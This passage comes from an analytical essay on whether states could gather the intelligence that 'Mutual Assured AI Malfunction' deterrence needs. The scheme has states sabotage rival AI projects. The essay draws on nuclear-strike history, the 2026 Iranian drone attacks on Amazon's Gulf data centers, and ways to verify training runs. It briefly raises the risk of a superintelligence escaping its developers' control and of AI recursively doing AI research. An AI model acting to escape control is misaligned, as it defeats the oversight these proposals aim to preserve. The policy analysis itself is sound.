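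This could happen, but it would make AI more like nuclear technology, where centrifuges already let governments avoid building large, conspicuous reactors. Intelligence agencies kept looking for nuclear programs, but they had to rely more on tracking purchases, on defectors and on inspections. For now, the companies with the best models still build enormous data centers, which are easier to find than centrifuge plants.

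Critics can make a stronger case by pointing to the weights. Nuclear programs have always had parts that people could copy, such as centrifuge blueprints, but a government with blueprints still had to build the machines and produce fissile material. Outsiders could find, count and sometimes destroy the facilities and equipment this required. A trained model's weights are the finished product, so whoever receives a copy can skip the work of producing them.

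## What intelligence do proposals to disable rival AI projects depend on?

Destroying every copy of a finished AI model would be very hard, so a government that wants to keep a rival from having one would need to act before the model is finished. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argued that states would deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage those bids. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

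In 2023, before MAIM was proposed, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in Time for an international moratorium on advanced AI and wrote that its members should be willing to destroy a violator's data center by airstrike. Under MAIM, states could threaten each other without such an agreement.

### The case for mutual sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers critics. Superintelligence would be AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. A country that had it alone might invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies too. Rivals could not rely on the country's promises, so they would try to disrupt its project.

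States could start with covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The original paper recommended building data centers in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation.

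The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other could retaliate. But a government that retaliates only needs to know that somebody has attacked it, whereas MAIM requires it to judge an unfinished project in another country. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. A government would need intelligence to do four things, and the strikes since 1981 offer a warning about each:

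1. Detect a threatening project. The coalition began bombing Iraq in 1991 with two of its 21 nuclear sites on the target list.
2. Recognize the moment to act. Before the Osirak raid, rival Israeli estimates of how soon Iraq could have a bomb ran from one year to ten.
3. Find enough of the project's parts. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, but the fuel stayed hidden until 2026.
4. Confirm the result. Inspectors still don't know where Iran's enriched uranium is.

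### Detecting a threatening project

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives examples of a false positive and a false negative. In the first, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and the United States wrongly concludes that China is racing ahead. In the second, American spies miss a powerful new design for AI models.

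Arnold thinks that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress because better algorithms, model designs and training data may matter just as much. His main evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model called R1 in January 2025. It had spent much less than American companies and used much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. (The agencies may have known more than the officials did. The CIA knew that Al-Shifa made medicines, but the people choosing the target had not heard.)

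Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They also call security at most AI companies remarkably lax, so a capable spy service could learn a good deal from inside. This answer is reasonable for now, but it depends on companies staying careless. A company that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to improve its security, and foreign agencies would then learn less.

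### Recognizing the moment to act

The original paper's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs a better one. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this is nearly the last moment to react. He thinks the process could plausibly outrun any attempt to notice it and respond. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.) Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would be plenty of time to respond.

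Even if they are right about the speed, an agency may not be able to tell when the recursion has begun. Abecassis points out that AI is already speeding up researchers' work and will continue to do so gradually, so no single step may seem worth a confrontation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think we are arguably seeing the early stages already, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. Satellite images can't show whether AI is still helping researchers or has replaced them, because that depends on who directs the work.

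Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published a critique of MAIM in 2025, which Mazarr summarizes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They found it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. They feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

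Israel had to decide once whether to strike Osirak, but states practicing MAIM would have to make such decisions repeatedly for years. Suppose an agency reviews a rival's projects every month, with a 2 percent chance each time of wrongly concluding that one has crossed the line. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 52 percent. If two countries watch each other this way, the chance rises to 77 percent.

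Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with mild measures so that a false alarm would do less harm. In the worst case, they write, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had crossed a line. That would work only if the rival recognized the sabotage. Large training runs already break down often, so engineers might mistake a small covert attack for another hardware fault.

### Does deterrence need precise knowledge?

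Hendrycks and Khoja reject the idea that MAIM fails without exact red lines. They argue that deterrence means shaping how a rival sees its risks, and that a vague threat can do this. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Judges likewise enforce laws that use vague words like "reasonable".

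The power grid example shows that a government can leave its threat vague, but not that it can act on vague information, because a national blackout is impossible to miss. With AI, the rival may not know where the line is, and the government making the threat may not know whether anyone has crossed it. A cautious country might then stay well back from the line, but it might also conclude that it could be attacked whatever it did and would gain little by holding back.

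Inspections could reduce this uncertainty, and the original paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular because a government needs inspections to know when its threat applies, but would get them only if the threat already worked. The government could instead threaten something easier to identify, such as a rival's ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis thinks states would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process that begins with spying and develops into agreed verification as both sides come to prefer it to an unrestrained race.

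They also suggest that a rival would amply confirm its hostile intentions if it ignored warnings, refused to negotiate and hardened its data centers. History gives little support for this. Saddam obstructed inspectors even after destroying his weapons, and Iran had reason to fear bombing regardless of the purpose of its buried plant. A company threatened with sabotage would protect its data centers whether it was building superintelligence or a commercial chatbot.

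How sure a government should be before it acts depends partly on how bad it would be to wait. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, with no way to rehearse, while the defender added decoys. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that falls behind is in less danger than Hendrycks and Khoja fear, and it can demand better evidence before acting. Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong.

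IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's, so an intelligence agency would also have to estimate the gap between the two countries' AI. It could misjudge its own country's progress as well as the rival's, since companies may keep their best models secret from their own government.

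### Finding enough of it

In the RAND critique, Mazarr also questions whether the United States or China could carry out the threat. He says neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind the narrower task of disrupting one dangerous project, perhaps by blocking its hardware supply, which they think a powerful state could do for months or years. Disrupting one project involves fewer targets, but the attacker has to know which data centers the project uses and whether it could continue in others.

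Abecassis's historical test is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2009 and 2010. He writes that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, even though the attack succeeded. AI hardware varies more and belongs to many organizations, so operators would probably notice a similar attack and switch off the power before it spread far. If someone corrupted a training run instead, engineers could go back to an earlier saved copy.

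In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides down but didn't stop either project. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results of war games depend heavily on their designers' assumptions.

If sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it may not deter a government that believes the prize is world domination. The RAND researchers add that a government loses about as much by giving up its project under threat as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They argue that MAIM would still be useful because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose less dangerous methods.

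Delay can be valuable, but an attacker also needs to know when the delay has ended. After the Osirak raid, nobody outside Iraq could tell. An AI project could recover faster than a nuclear one if its staff, methods and saved weights survived and it could rent or buy chips elsewhere.

### The attacks on Gulf data centers

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site supported American military operations, but Iran has not published evidence for this. There is also no public evidence that any of the sites was training advanced AI models.

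Amazon divides its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centers kept apart so that one failure does not stop all of them. Iranian strikes damaged several zones in Bahrain and effectively took the whole region offline, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. In the UAE, Amazon could not recover data in one of three zones. Customers had to shift their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that some data in both countries was permanently lost.

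Amazon said it could not restore what customers had hosted "exclusively" in the UAE zone. Customers with copies elsewhere still had their data. An AI developer with backups elsewhere would likewise keep its model, though it would lose its chips.

Amazon announced this on 15 September, more than six months after the drones hit, following what it called a thorough assessment. It owned the buildings and could send engineers inside. An attacker trying to confirm the result from satellite images would have had much less evidence.

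TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have attacked Bahrain again, firing cruise missiles at Amazon's "central data infrastructure" there. Haranas attributes the damage to the March drones, so it is unclear what further damage the missiles did, if they hit.

These attacks required far less intelligence than MAIM would. Iran only needed to know where the buildings were to disrupt banks and businesses and unsettle investors. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the continuing outage as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions. To stop a particular AI project, Iran would also have needed to know what the chips were computing and where else the work could continue.

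### Alternatives proposed in 2026

Several researchers have since proposed ways to make sabotage less tempting. In his early 2026 essay, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while investing enough to keep up and making their societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience and would not try to win the race or slow it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to trample them.

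Mazarr's plan still needs intelligence. He wants the "maximum possible knowledge" of Chinese AI programs, and expects intelligence on them to become more important than reporting on foreign armies. But a mistake would usually be less dangerous under his plan, because a government that overestimated a rival would spend too much on defense rather than attack a harmless data center.

Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country a decisive lead. Reports that recent advances shocked the leading companies' own researchers give reason to doubt this, though it may prove right. The plan would also protect American AI by hiding and dispersing parts of it. But if China did the same, the United States would find it harder to get the knowledge Mazarr wants, as it did when Iraq dispersed its nuclear program after 1981.

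*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, recommends that the United States threaten consequences, such as sanctions, for anyone who steals model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure. The government would keep a detailed policy secret and publish a less specific one. If the United States adopted this, a country considering sabotage under MAIM would also have to weigh the risk of American retaliation. But Mueller notes that covert sabotage may be hard to trace, which weakens any threat to punish it.

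Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into a race. American analysts who assume that China is racing could easily misread a new data center, much as analysts who assumed that Iraq had chemical weapons misread tanker trucks.

### What inspectors could learn inside

Agreed inspections could answer some questions that spying and satellites cannot. An inspector inside a data center could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records, read the logs of past computing jobs, and interview the engineers. If the agreement allowed it, the inspector could also test an unreleased model.

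Inspectors could check the logs by taking a copy of the model that the developer saved during training, repeating the next stretch of training on chips they controlled, and comparing the result with the next saved copy. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 1,000 stretches but has falsified 100 of them to hide other work. Inspectors who repeated 30 stretches at random would have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false one, and would need 3 percent of the original computing. They would have to allow for small differences, since the same training on different chips seldom gives identical numbers.

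This check works only on training runs that the developer has declared. Inspectors would need other methods to find undeclared data centers, such as checking suppliers' records, which one 2025 verification paper proposed. Even complete access to a building could not prove that nobody had copied the weights elsewhere.

Governments and companies may also refuse to let inspectors see this much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspecting it would mean looking into a country's military and economic secrets. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge, but someone who repeats part of a training run may learn how to train the model. Arnold warns that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from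 stealing it.

Software could do some of the checking and report only whether a data center had followed the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections and devices that verify where chips are, and in September 2025 they called the early research promising. A month earlier, Arnold had objected that the AI tools for such checks did not yet exist.

Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that requires military AI to be recognizably different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and lucrative markets. The cartel could help inspectors recognize an AI weapon, but it would do little to stop a civilian company from building a general-purpose system powerful enough to upset the balance between states, which is the danger MAIM is meant to address.

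The threat of sabotage might also make inspections harder to arrange. Hendrycks and Khoja expect pressure to push states toward transparency, but Iran has refused normal inspections while under threat. A state that agreed to inspections of its data centers would want some assurance that its rivals would not use the results to choose targets.

Abecassis would set the limits much earlier, on advanced chip factories or on how many chips anyone could gather in data centers. Agencies can already observe both far better than they can observe research, and inspectors could check them without seeing model weights. But these limits would also hold back useful AI, and governments would have to accept them before anyone knew which project was dangerous.
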